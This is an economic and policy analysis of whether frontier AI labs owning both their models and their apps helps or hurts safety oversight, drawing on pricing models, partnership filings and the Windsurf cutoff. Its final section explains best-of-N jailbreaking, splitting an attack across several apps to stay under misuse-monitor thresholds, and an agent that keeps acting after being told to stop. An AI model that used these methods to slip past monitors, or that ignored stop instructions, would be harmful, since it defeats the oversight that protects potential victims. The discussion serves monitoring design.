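# Does vertical integration by frontier AI labs help or hurt safety oversight?

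## How AI models reach users and who oversees them

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train AI models at the leading edge of the technology. They earn money from a model by selling access to other firms, which build it into their own software, and by running their own applications, such as OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Vertical integration is economists' term for one firm owning successive stages of production. Here the stages are the model and the application people use, so an integrated lab competes with some of its own customers.

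Who owns the model and the application matters for safety because people can use AI models to do harm, such as by writing malware, and because models can go wrong without anyone intending it. Somebody has to notice these problems, step in, let outsiders check the work and answer to the authorities. A lab that owns only the model shares those jobs with the application's owner, while a lab that owns both does them alone. The lab that owns both probably knows more and can act faster, but there is no second company looking at the same product that might catch what the lab missed or preferred to ignore.

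### The layers of the industry

TechTalks' *How the AI arms race moved from smart models to full-stack infrastructure* divides the industry into four layers, from bottom to top: the chips that do the calculations; the cloud, which is the data centers and servers that house the chips; the model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT; and the application, the program a person opens.

Few large firms stay in the layer where they started. OpenAI is developing a chip with the semiconductor company Broadcom to run its trained models, and plans to deploy it by the end of 2026. Nvidia, which dominates the chip layer, gives away its own AI models, and everyone who runs them needs chips. According to TechTalks, firms expand for commercial reasons, because a firm in only one layer has its margins squeezed by firms in the layers above and below.

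The last step, from model to application, matters most for safety oversight because that is where people use the model for a particular purpose. Competition problems may also be worst there. *Foundation Models and Generative AI Applications* (2025), an article on competition policy, argues that policymakers have concentrated on chips, cloud services and data, while customer lock-in and foreclosure (denying rivals an input or customers, or worsening their terms) are most likely at the application end.

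### One request, three channels

Someone might paste the source code of a hospital's booking system into an AI model and ask it to find the security flaws. This is routine maintenance if the hospital's own technician is asking, but it may be the first step of a break-in if a stranger is. The request could be identical in both cases, so oversight depends a lot on who can see information beyond the request itself.

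In the simplest channel, the person uses the lab's own app, such as Claude Code. The lab holds the account, the payment details and perhaps a history of earlier requests. It receives the text on its own servers and keeps it for as long as its policy and the customer's contract allow. It can also change anything in the product, whether by retraining the model, adding a warning, removing a feature or closing the account. The same company is subject to laws aimed at firms that develop models and laws aimed at firms that serve the public. Business accounts are slightly less simple, because an employer stands between the lab and the person typing. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, reports that the accounting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. Deloitte presumably knows far more about those people than Anthropic does.

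If the person instead uses a third-party app built on the lab's model, the request goes first to the firm that runs the app. That firm's software may add instructions or trim the code before sending the result to the lab through an API, the interface that lets other firms' software use the model. The lab knows the firm, which has a paid account, but may know nothing about the person. Either company may store the text, though under a zero data retention contract the lab does not keep prompts or outputs after it has answered. Buyers care about such terms. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists data retention issues with Anthropic's Fable model among the reasons the company's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026.

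Control is split in the same way. The lab can alter the model or cut off the app's developer, but it cannot redesign the app's sign-up checks or suspend one of the app's users. The developer can do both, and can also switch to another lab. The coding app Cursor grew while letting programmers send prompts to several labs' models, so parts of a single suspicious project could reach three labs, and only Cursor would be able to see the whole project. Legal responsibility is also broadly split. Rules for model developers bind the lab, and consumer protection or privacy rules bind the app's developer in its dealings with the public. When harm occurs, people can reasonably disagree about which of the two is at fault.

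Cloud resale adds another company between the lab and the user. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, where businesses rent AI models alongside ordinary computing. If the app's developer buys the model there, three firms are involved in each answer, and the law could place duties on any of them. The developer knows the user, and the cloud company knows the developer's account. What the lab learns and who holds the text depend on the lab's arrangement with the cloud company. The cloud company can suspend a customer or stop offering a model, but it cannot retrain the model.

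A lab can still be closely involved in sales made through a cloud company. 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* relays a Reuters report on the confidential prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. Anthropic describes itself there as the principal in these sales, meaning the party that sets the price and delivers the service, and it sometimes has a direct contract with the customer even when Amazon or Google collects the money. The cloud companies, in turn, can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms.

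### How far integration has gone

Google is the most vertically integrated of the four firms in the table. TechTalks calls it the only company native to all four layers, with its own chips, a large cloud business, the Gemini models, and applications that include Search and the Workspace office programs. Sacra reports that the Gemini app alone has more than a billion monthly users. The other three firms started in fewer layers and expanded into those above or below.

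| Firm | Chips and computing | Models | Main own apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Own chips and own cloud | Gemini | Gemini app, Search, Workspace |
| OpenAI | Cloud partners; own chip in preparation | GPT | ChatGPT, Codex (coding) |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and other suppliers | Claude | Claude, Claude Code |
| SpaceX | Own Colossus supercomputer | Grok | Grok, Cursor |

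SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, is on the list because it merged with Musk's AI lab, xAI, and then bought Cursor's developer, Anysphere. It announced the purchase, for $60 billion in stock, on June 16, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX to acquire vibe coding startup Cursor for $60B* (2026). The deal took effect on August 14, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). Before the deal, Cursor was a third-party app for every lab whose models it offered. It had begun to reduce its dependence on those labs by adapting Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone may download, into a cheaper model of its own. Cursor now falls into two channels, as an own app when SpaceX's Grok answers a request and as a third-party app when it passes the request to a rival lab.

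It is hard to establish how much of the labs' business runs through their own apps. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as first reported in The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. About half came from consumers and half from businesses, and the business half had doubled in three months, according to 孙 (2026), in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly 100 million of them paying. The split between consumers and businesses doesn't separate app revenue from API revenue, because the business half includes both API sales and Codex, OpenAI's own coding app. In January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the API business had added over $1 billion of annualized revenue in a month, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's API business grew by $1 billion ARR last month* pointed out that this measures growth and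 leaves the API's share of the total unknown.

Anthropic's figures also don't separate out revenue from its own apps. According to Sacra, Anthropic reported $33.2 billion of revenue for the first nine months of 2026, with 79% from usage charges and 21% from subscriptions. But large business customers of the Claude apps pay for usage at API rates on top of a per-seat fee, so the 79% probably includes a good deal of app revenue. The 21% is therefore a rough lower bound on the apps' share, which could be much higher.

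The cloud share is clearer, at least for 2025. That year 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon's and Google's clouds, up from 11% in 2023 and 32% in 2024, and about 16 cents of each of those dollars went back to the two companies in fees, in 龙's account. Anthropic launched Claude Code in the same year. So the lab was moving into applications while resellers handled a growing part of its sales, and a claim that the industry is simply "integrating" misses half of this. (Comparisons between the two labs' totals need care as well. Anthropic counts the full value of cloud sales as revenue, whereas in some channels OpenAI counts only its own cut, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) explains.)

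### Ownership, partnership and exclusive contract

Several of the ties between these companies resemble ownership but give less control. An owner can order a product withdrawn, merge two teams, or demand the usage records. A partner has the rights its contract grants, plus any influence it has as a large investor, supplier or customer. An exclusive contract is narrower still, because it only restricts whom a firm may deal with, and it need not involve shares.

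The best public account of the partnerships is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency. The FTC ordered five companies to provide documents about three partnerships. According to public reports at the time, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. In return, the cloud companies received equity and rights to a share of revenue. To varying degrees, they also gained exclusivity, consultation rights, and possible influence through board seats. The labs had to spend much of the money on their investor's cloud services.

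Two of the FTC staff's observations bear on oversight. Some of the agreements let the cloud company build the lab's model into its own products, which creates third-party apps whose owner is unusually well informed. The cloud companies also gained access to sensitive information, including customer usage and revenue numbers, that they could use to develop competing products. The staff were writing about competition, and their evidence from the companies stops in September 2024. They said their report was not a formal legal or economic analysis, and they did not judge whether anyone had broken the law. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) describes the report's significance as uncertain under the Trump administration, since it dates from the previous one.

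The sums have since grown enormously without bringing more formal control. Amazon's holding in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper, according to an April 2026 filing reported by Fortune (2026), and consisted entirely of convertible notes (debt that can turn into shares) and non-voting stock. The cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its public prospectus, describe a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners. A company owned by the founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while a trust with no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. Amazon therefore cannot simply instruct Anthropic to change Claude.

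A cloud company that resells a lab's models can also put pressure on the lab as its supplier of computing power. Anthropic owes at least $269 billion for computing to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which resell its models, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic told investors that depending on such companies could create conflicts of interest and hurt its access to computing power. SpaceX is in a similar position, since it competes with Anthropic and also rents capacity on Colossus to it for $1.25 billion a month, according to TechTalks.

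Partnerships can also turn into ownership quickly. In April 2026, SpaceX and Cursor were collaborators, and SpaceX could either pay $10 billion for their joint work or buy Cursor for $60 billion (Bloomberg Government, *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion*, 2026). Four months later, SpaceX owned Cursor. FTC staff had noted that the cloud partnerships could also lead to a full acquisition.

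### Four oversight tasks

"Oversight" covers several jobs, and integration need not push them all in the same direction.

Misuse monitoring means examining how people use a model in order to find and stop harmful activity. In the hospital example, a lab with its own app can check whether the account belongs to the hospital and what else it has asked for, which is the main reason to expect integration to help. The main worry is that a lab may be tempted to overlook violations to keep the revenue. According to Sacra's summary, Anthropic estimated that customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Any firm that polices its own customers faces this temptation, however it sells to them, but with a third-party app at least two firms might object.

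Vertical integration also affects incident response, which involves stopping a failure, repairing it and telling the people who need to know. An integrated lab can withdraw a feature and patch the model on the same day without negotiating with anyone. But it can also decide on its own that an episode was too minor to mention, and no other company will have its own records of what happened.

An external audit is an examination of a model, product or company by outsiders. Integration could make audits more realistic, because a single firm can give auditors access to the whole system as people use it, including filters and account checks, but the firm can also refuse. Integration may also reduce the number of independent app developers or worsen their access to models, which they test constantly because their own products depend on them.

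The last task is public regulation, in which governments make and enforce rules. A regulator facing an integrated lab can question and fine a single company, which can't shift the blame to a separate app developer or cloud company. But that company will also know far more about its systems than the regulator does, and if a billion people rely on its app, the regulator will find it much harder to order the model switched off.

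## How integration changes prices, usage and the treatment of rival apps

A lab that owns both the model and the application does not have to buy the model from another firm, so its app tends to be cheaper and more widely used, which creates more activity to oversee. Ownership also changes how the lab wants to treat other firms' apps, which affects how many independent developers keep testing its model.

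### The double markup

In a simple example, one lab supplies the model behind one coding app. Each unit of use, say a thousand requests, costs the lab 20 dollars to serve, and the app's owner has no costs beyond what it pays the lab. At a price of P dollars per unit, customers buy Q = 100 − P units.

If the two firms are separate, the lab sets a wholesale price, w, and the app's owner then sets the app's price, P. The owner's profit is (P − w)(100 − P), which is highest at P = (100 + w)/2. The lab can predict this, so it expects to sell (100 − w)/2 units and earn a profit of (w − 20)(100 − w)/2, which is highest at w = 60. The app's owner then charges 80 and sells 20 units. A firm that owned both would maximize (P − 20)(100 − P), so it would charge 60 and sell 40 units.

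The integrated firm charges less and still earns more. When an independent app owner considers raising its price, it counts only its own lost sales and ignores the 40 that the lab loses on each unsold unit. An integrated firm bears that loss itself. The higher price under separate ownership is the double markup.

| | One integrated firm | Lab and app separate | Lab, reseller and app separate |
|---|---|---|---|
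| Price | 60 | 80 | 90 |
| Units used | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Firms' combined profit | 1,600 | 1,200 | 700 |
| Consumers' gain | 800 | 200 | 50 |
| Total surplus | 2,400 | 1,400 | 750 |
| Outside harm at 60 per unit | 2,400 | 1,200 | 600 |
| Surplus minus harm | 0 | 200 | 150 |

Consumers' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they did pay. Total surplus is that gain plus the firms' profits.

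*Doubling Back on Double Marginalization* (Linnemer, 2022) traces this idea to Cournot, who in 1838 imagined separate monopolists selling the copper and the zinc for brass. Economists usually credit Spengler's *Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy* (1950), but Linnemer finds only an informal treatment there. The table's last column uses Linnemer's formula for longer chains. Cloud resale creates such a chain, but the column probably overstates the effect for Claude because Anthropic sets the price in those sales and the cloud company takes a fee.

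According to Slade (2020), removing the double markup has received more attention in competition policy than any other benefit of vertical mergers. But this benefit is easy to overestimate. If several labs with equally good models competed for the app's business, w would fall towards 20 and the app would charge 60 with or without a merger. Contracts can also provide some of the benefit without a merger. Hart and Tirole (1990) noted that in principle a profit-sharing agreement between independent firms removes the same conflict over prices. However, an independent firm can divert money or misreport its profits, which an owner is better placed to prevent.

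### When more use means more harm

Total surplus leaves out harm to people who are neither buying nor selling, such as patients whose records a thief steals with the app's help. If this harm averages 60 per unit, subtracting it reduces the separate firms' surplus from 1,400 to 200 and the integrated firm's from 2,400 to zero. The double markup was preventing use that would have done more harm than good. The separate firms' price of 80 happens to be exactly right in this example, because a unit costs 20 to serve and does 60 of harm, so it is worthwhile only if the buyer values it at 80 or more.

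James Buchanan pointed out in *External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure* (1969) that a pollution tax that would improve a competitive industry can make matters worse under a monopoly, because a monopolist already sells too little. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *17.4 Market Structure and Externalities* says that a market without full competition may produce either more or less pollution than is best.

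Integration might also make each unit safer, because the lab can see more and act faster. If it reduces harm to h per unit, the integrated total is 2,400 − 40h, which exceeds 200 only if h is below 55. That requires a cut of about 8%, which doesn't sound hard. But at 55 per unit, total outside harm still rises from 1,200 to 2,200, and gains to the firms and their customers offset the increase. Total harm falls only if h is below 30, half its original level. A merger could easily bring h below 55 but not below 30, which would benefit the economy overall while increasing the harm to victims.

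The effect of integration depends heavily on who the extra users are. They value the app at between 60 and 80, since anyone who valued it more was already buying. Criminals who expect to make a lot of money from an attack would probably have paid 80 anyway. If all the harm comes from such criminals, integration adds 20 harmless units, total harm stays at 1,200, and the net total rises from 200 to 1,200. Integration looks much worse than it does in the table if the harm comes from careless or curious people who only try the app once it is cheap.

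### An app that can no longer switch models

The example also assumes that the app would run on the same model whoever owned it. An independent app can switch to a better model when one appears, but an app owned by a lab may not be free to.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study this trade-off with a two-period economic model. In the first period, an app developer pays a lab a fee for each use of its AI model and spends effort adapting that model to the app's purpose. In the second, a rival lab offers another AI model and the developer can switch. Some of what the developer has learned works only with the first lab's model, which favors staying. The parameter k measures the strength of this learning. But whatever the first lab has published about its technology makes the rival's model easier to adapt too. If the first lab and the developer merge,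 the fee disappears and, in the main version of the economic model, the app must use that lab's AI model in both periods.

When k is large, the merger raises the merged firms' joint profit, consumers' gain and total welfare. When k is small, it can lower all three. With the values that Xu and colleagues use for their charts and no learning (k = 0), the merged firm's app gets 6.25 units of use in each period. The separate developer's app gets 3.1 units in the first period, when the lab charges a high fee, and 14.1 in the second, after the developer switches to the cheaper rival. Consumers' gain over the two periods is about 104 with separate firms and 39 with the merger. Solving their equations shows that the two gains are equal when k is about 0.17. At that level, the merged firm's experience in the first period cuts the cost of adapting its own model by more than half in the second.

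So integration need not increase use. Over both periods, the merged firm's app gets 12.5 units and the separate one 17.2. If harm rises with use, this merger reduces harm while also making consumers worse off, which is the opposite of what happened in the double-markup example. (Xu and colleagues' own measure of welfare does not include outside harm.)

They also examine a merged firm that may use the rival's model for some of its work. The firm does so when it is more profitable, and welfare is then higher than if the app had to use the lab's own model for everything. Cursor under SpaceX is closer to this case, since it offers other labs' models alongside Grok. But Xu and colleagues warn that an owner can discourage the use of a rival model in several ways, even when the app offers it.

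### Selling a rival's product next to your own

The soft drink industry offers a close parallel to Cursor's position. Coca-Cola and PepsiCo make concentrate, and bottlers turn it into drinks and set the prices that shops pay. Many bottlers also handled Dr Pepper and other brands from an independent company, the Dr Pepper Snapple Group. In 2009 and 2010, Coca-Cola and PepsiCo bought their largest bottlers but not all of them, so the mergers affected only some parts of the United States.

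In *The Competitive Impact of Vertical Integration by Multiproduct Firms*, Luco and Marshall (2020) measured how the mergers affected prices. Their data cover about 49 million combinations of store, week and product from 2007 to 2012. They compared prices for the same drink in places with and without a merged bottler, and for different drinks within the same store.

In theory, vertical integration has two effects. A bottler that is integrated with Coca-Cola no longer pays a markup on Coca-Cola concentrate, so it has a reason to cut the price of Coke. It also now earns more on a bottle of Coke than on one of Dr Pepper, so it has a reason to raise the price of Dr Pepper and push customers towards Coke.

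Both effects appeared. Dr Pepper Snapple brands that a merged bottler handled became 1.2–1.5% more expensive, while the bottlers' own brands became 0.8–1.2% cheaper, although some of these estimated decreases are not statistically significant. Revenue rose by 1.7% for Coca-Cola's products and 2.2% for PepsiCo's, and fell by 1.3% for Dr Pepper Snapple's. When popular products were given more weight, Dr Pepper Snapple's prices rose by 4.8%, but the average price of all soft drinks did not change significantly. The FTC had allowed the mergers on conditions about how the companies handled information and compensation, but those conditions did not prevent the price rise.

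SpaceX earns a margin on both the model and the app when a Cursor user chooses Grok, but only on the app when the user chooses Claude. Like the merged bottler, it therefore has a reason to make Claude slightly more expensive inside Cursor. The effects in soft drinks were small, but a bottler needs Dr Pepper concentrate to make Dr Pepper, while a coding app can change which model it recommends or uses by default, and many users may not notice.

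Results from other industries vary. In the earlier research that Luco and Marshall review, vertical mergers lowered prices in cement and concrete, but studies of wholesale gasoline and most studies of pay television reached less favorable conclusions. Crawford and colleagues found that some integrated television companies either refused to sell programs to rival distributors or charged them more. An integrated lab could likewise refuse to sell rival apps access to its models or charge them more for it.

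### Why a lab might not bother to cut off rivals

Economists associated with the University of Chicago long doubted that firms gain from this kind of foreclosure. Linnemer describes their thinking on vertical integration as partly an oral tradition, learned from teachers such as Aaron Director. The argument is simple enough to check with the numbers above.

Suppose the lab has no app of its own and many equally good independent apps use its model. They compete so hard that each charges only what it pays the lab. The lab sets w at 60, customers buy 40 units, and the lab earns 1,600. If the lab now launches its own app and cuts off the others, it charges 60, sells 40 units and still earns 1,600, because it was already collecting all the available profit. The lab also gains when the independent apps improve. If every customer would pay 10 more for them, the lab can raise w to 65, sell 45 units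 and earn 2,025. Cutting those apps off in favor of its own unimproved app would cost it 425.

This argument assumes that the lab has a bottleneck (an input that rivals need and cannot easily replace), that it can charge whatever it likes for it, and that its customers trust it to stick to its terms. Since the 1980s, other economists have built models in which one of these assumptions fails. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) reviews the main ones and adds a model of AI markets.

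Salop and Scheffman (1983, 1987) showed that a firm can profit by raising its rivals' costs, without selling at a loss. The rivals raise their prices to cover the extra cost, and some of their customers switch to the firm. A lab that can't charge the full monopoly price for its API might gain more from raising rival apps' costs than it loses in API sales.

Ordover, Saloner and Salop (1990) showed that a merger can raise rivals' costs even when the input is not a bottleneck. Suppose two labs sell equivalent models and their competition keeps the wholesale price low. One merges with an app and stops supplying all others. The remaining apps can buy only from the other lab, which raises its price, and the merged firm's app benefits because its competitors have become more expensive. This result depends on the merged lab staying out of the wholesale market, even though it could profit by returning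 and undercutting the other lab's higher price.

Rey and Tirole's (2007) argument starts from private deals. Suppose the lab supplies two apps and wants to sell 20 units to each, so that the final price is 60. After signing with one app, the lab can gain by secretly offering the other a larger quantity, because part of the loss from the lower price falls on the app that has already signed. Both apps expect this and refuse to pay as though the price will stay at 60. In the standard version of the model, the apps sell a total of about 53 units at 47, and the lab and apps together earn about 1,420 instead of 1,600. The lab can solve this problem by merging with one app and refusing to supply the other. The price then returns to 60, so this merger hurts consumers, while the one that removed the double markup helped them. Labs do negotiate privately with large customers, so the argument is at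 least plausible for AI.

It is hard to know how much weight to give such models. *The Antitrust Treatment of Vertical Restraints Beyond the Possibility Theorems* (2017) argues that most of them prove only that harm is possible and offer little help in deciding when it is likely. Someone with a case to argue can pick whichever model supports it. The useful question for AI is therefore what to measure to tell whether a lab gains from treating rivals badly.

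### Worse service for rival apps

Besanson's model is an attempt at this. A lab doesn't have to refuse to serve a rival app. It can send answers more slowly, set tighter usage limits, accept less text in each request or hold back new features. (Besanson also treats gated release, the practice of offering a stronger model only to approved customers, as a possible means of foreclosure, while accepting that safety can justify it.)

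The lab chooses how good a service to give its own app and how good a service to give each rival. Better service costs more to provide. According to the model, the lab gives rivals worse service than its own app if

α m_U s_U [(1 − s_U) + s] > p ρ η / q_i

The left side is what the lab gains when its own app has an advantage. Here α is the share of an app's quality that depends on the lab's service, m_U is the lab's profit margin on its own app, s_U is that app's market share, and s is each rival's market share. The right side is the API revenue at risk. Here p is the API price, ρ is the probability that a rival uses the lab's API, and η is the percentage by which that probability falls when service gets 1% worse. The quality of service that rivals receive, q_i, ranges from 0 to 1, and γ sets how quickly the cost of good service rises.

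With α = 0.75, m_U = 0.5, s_U = 0.4, s = 0.05, ρ = η = 0.5 and γ = 1, the left side is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.0975, and the lab's best quality for its own app is 0.09. The best quality for rivals solves γq_i = pρη/q_i − αm_U s_U s. At the paper's baseline price, p = 0.15, q_i is 0.19 and the right side is about 0.197, so the lab does not degrade rivals' service. The equations imply that it would serve rivals better than itself, but Besanson rules this out as implausible because all the apps share the same computers. At p = 0.02, q_i falls to about 0.067 and the right side to 0.075, so the lab serves its own app better by about 0.023. The lab starts to favor its own app when the price falls below roughly 0.035.

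Most of that gap arises because the lab earns more from its own app than from the API and invests accordingly. The term for the customers the lab wins back by making rival apps worse, αm_U s_U s, is only 0.0075 here, and without it the gap would still be about 0.019. A regulator therefore could not infer from a measured gap that the lab intended any harm.

The result is also closer to the Chicago argument than it might seem. A lab that earns a good price from its API has a reason to keep API customers happy. Degradation is profitable when API sales bring in little compared with the lab's own app. Competition between labs pushes p down, which makes degradation more tempting, but it also lets apps switch to other labs, which raises η and has the opposite effect. In the example with p = 0.02, the gap disappears once η reaches about 0.88. Besanson accepts that software for routing requests among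 several labs weakens the incentive, and that the model, which includes only one lab, fits best where an app depends heavily on one lab's particular features.

Besanson then reports the gap for actual firms: 0.27 for Google (the highest of the group), 0.20 for OpenAI and about 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business. Besanson says readers can in principle reconstruct these figures from the listed inputs, but the figures for Google and OpenAI do not follow from the formula.

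Google's inputs are α = 0.8, m_U = 0.4, 20 rivals and γ = 1. The gap is largest when the API revenue at risk is left out. Market shares cannot add up to more than 1, so each rival's share is at most (1 − s_U)/20, and the gap is at most 0.8 × 0.4 × 1.05 × s_U(1 − s_U). Since s_U(1 − s_U) never exceeds 0.25, the gap cannot exceed about 0.084, which is less than a third of the reported 0.27 and well below 0.20, the bottom of Besanson's range for Google. OpenAI's inputs (α = 0.75, m_U = 0.5) cannot produce a gap above 0.19, even with a single rival. If the API revenue is included at the paper's baseline values, neither company has any reason to degrade rivals' service, whatever its market share.

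The explanation may lie in the scores Besanson gives each firm for the breadth of its own products. Besanson attributes the ranking mainly to these scores and to profit margins, but the scores do not appear in the formula. If Google and OpenAI had the same market shares, the formula would put OpenAI first. Besanson describes the numbers as illustrative, not as estimates of what the firms do. Still, the paper's figure of $35–95 billion a year in losses from discrimination builds on the same gaps, so it deserves little confidence. The condition remains useful as a list of things to measure.

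Measuring the gap directly would be better. Besanson proposes sending identical requests through a lab's own app and through its API, at the same time of day and over several months. This comparison is still difficult because the lab's app may add instructions, look up documents or reuse stored answers. A lab may also screen API traffic from unknown users more carefully for safety, which could delay their answers and look in the data just like an attempt to handicap rivals. Besanson would therefore make allowance for abuse prevention, but a lab that does want to handicap rivals could then use abuse prevention as an excuse.

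As of April 2026, Besanson knew of no public evidence that Anthropic favored Claude Code over other coding apps. Developers had complained that Claude Opus 4.6 got worse shortly before its successor came out, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to newer projects. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Outsiders would have had trouble telling a deliberate move from a shortage of capacity.

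### Windsurf loses Claude

Windsurf, a coding app that offered models from several labs, said that in June 2025 Anthropic cut off nearly all of its direct supply of Claude 3.x models with less than a week's notice (Cognition, *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability*, 2025). Bloomberg had already reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Windsurf said it had been willing to pay for the capacity throughout and had wanted to keep recommending Claude.

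Other companies that hosted Claude could not immediately replace the access Windsurf had lost. Windsurf withdrew direct access to these models from people on free accounts and trials, and offered a discount on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users could still reach Claude through Windsurf by entering an access key from their own Anthropic account. This made them Anthropic's direct customers, so the cutoff probably gave Anthropic more information about some of the people making requests.

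Anthropic co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan explained the decision at a TechCrunch event a few days later. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), the main reason was the reported takeover. Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and that Anthropic preferred customers with whom it could build lasting partnerships. He also mentioned that Anthropic was short of computing power. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) pointed out that nobody had confirmed the purchase and that, as far as the public knew, Windsurf was still independent.

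Kaplan did not mention another possible motive. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a paper on whether labs should have to treat apps equally, notes that Anthropic's own Claude Code competed with Windsurf, and that Anthropic therefore had an additional incentive to give such apps lower priority.

Later events favor Kaplan's main explanation. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through, and Cognition, another maker of AI coding tools, agreed to buy the company. On July 16, Windsurf announced that all its paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Code competed with Windsurf throughout, so that rivalry alone cannot explain both the cutoff and the return. More computing power may have become available in the meantime, but the timing fits the change of buyer better. OpenAI's planned merger was therefore the one that mattered, and a lab with no apps of its own might have acted as Anthropic did.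 Any lab that still supplies Cursor is now in the position Kaplan called odd, because a rival lab owns the app.

For oversight, a lab's motive for cutting off a developer's access to its model may matter less than how much notice it gives. Developers of third-party apps are well placed to spot faults in a lab's model and say so publicly, but a developer that could lose the model within a week has a reason to be careful about what it says.

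## What a lab can see of misuse in each channel

Unless a cloud company is reselling the model, the lab receives the text of every request, whoever owns the app. The channels differ mainly in how much the lab knows about the sender and how long it may keep the text. For example, Windsurf users who switched to their own Anthropic access keys probably kept asking much the same questions, but Anthropic could now easily tell them apart.

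### The signals in each channel

A lab can see the account, payment details, history, device and network address of anyone who uses its own app, and it can compare these details across accounts. For example, it might notice that the stranger probing the hospital's booking system is paying with the same card as an account it banned last month. With a third-party app, only the developer can make such checks.

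Developers can narrow this gap. OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs both have an optional field for a user identifier, typically a scrambled form of a username or email address. The lab can use it to see that two requests came from the same person, without learning the person's name, and ask the developer to suspend that user. Without it, the lab may have to choose between doing nothing and cutting off the whole app. But the developer chooses the identifier, so a careless developer may leave the field empty and a dishonest one can invent a new user for every request. Two apps may also scramble the same email address differently, so the lab would not know that they share a user.

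The channels differ little in how much of the current conversation a lab can see. A model does not retain earlier messages, so an app normally resends the whole conversation with each new message. Even a lab that stores nothing can therefore see the current conversation from the beginning, but it cannot link that conversation to the user's next one.

A lab can also see tool actions in both channels. An AI agent acts through tools, which are programs that run commands, open files or search the web. The model writes a command, and the app runs it and usually sends back the result so the model can choose its next step. A lab that checks its API traffic can therefore watch an agent scan a hospital's network. The lab's own app can also record whether a person approved each command. A third-party app may not share that information with the lab. It can also save a program the model wrote and run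 it later without the lab finding out.

| Signal | Lab's own app, consumer account | Third-party app, through the API | Claude Fable on Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and payment | Lab has the user's | Lab has the developer's | Amazon has its customer's |
| Device and network address | Lab has the user's | Developer has the user's | App's owner has the user's |
| Current conversation | Lab | Lab | Amazon |
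| Earlier conversations | Lab, for 30 days or longer | Lab, typically for 30 days, unless the contract forbids it | Amazon, for up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Tool actions | Lab sees commands, results and approvals | Lab sees commands and any results the app returns | Amazon sees commands and any results the app returns |
| User identifier | Lab has the account itself | Optional, and chosen by the developer | Amazon has it, if anyone does |

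How much API misuse a lab can see depends heavily on the customer's contract. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and these may include prompts and answers. Customers with zero data retention can keep their text out of the logs, but they become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's rules, which in effect shifts part of the misuse monitoring from the lab to the app's developer.

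A lab does not always see how its own app is used. A company can run Claude Code, Anthropic's own app, on a model rented through Bedrock or Google's cloud. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Claude Code then follows the customer's cloud settings, and any retained text stays with the cloud company. So Anthropic may know less about a request from its own app than about one from a rival's app that uses its API.

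### Misuse that shows only across many requests

Some attacks use requests that look harmless or unimportant individually. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets past the model's safeguards. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 300 will work. Someone who checks only one of the failures sees an oddly worded question that the model refused to answer.

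Larger operations split the work instead of repeating it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, recounts an attack on roughly 50 organizations that Anthropic described in a September 2026 threat report. One AI agent delegated tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. An agent can also cause trouble that its user never intended. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of a system that keeps acting after someone tells it to stop. A monitor can recognize this only if it has access to both the instruction and what the system did next.

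A made-up scoring system shows why linking requests matters. Each question about weaknesses in a hospital's network adds 0.1 to a suspicion score, and an alarm sounds at 2. If an attacker sends 60 linked requests, they score 6 in total, and the alarm sounds at the twentieth. If the attacker spreads the 60 evenly over four apps and nobody links them, each app's 15 requests score 1.5 and no alarm sounds. With only three apps, each would get 20 requests and reach 2, which would set off the alarm.

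If all four apps use the same lab's model, the lab received all 60 requests and still missed the attack. It can't solve this by giving each app a single score for all its users, because an app with 1,000 users who each ask one innocent question about network security would score 100.

Lowering the alarm threshold to 1.5 would catch this attacker but would also cause more false alarms. Suppose that honest security workers send an average of five such requests a month, following a Poisson distribution. By chance, about one in 3 million of them would send 20 or more in a month, and about one in 4,400 would send 15 or more. The lower threshold would produce roughly 650 times as many false alarms. The attacker could still avoid it by using a fifth app.

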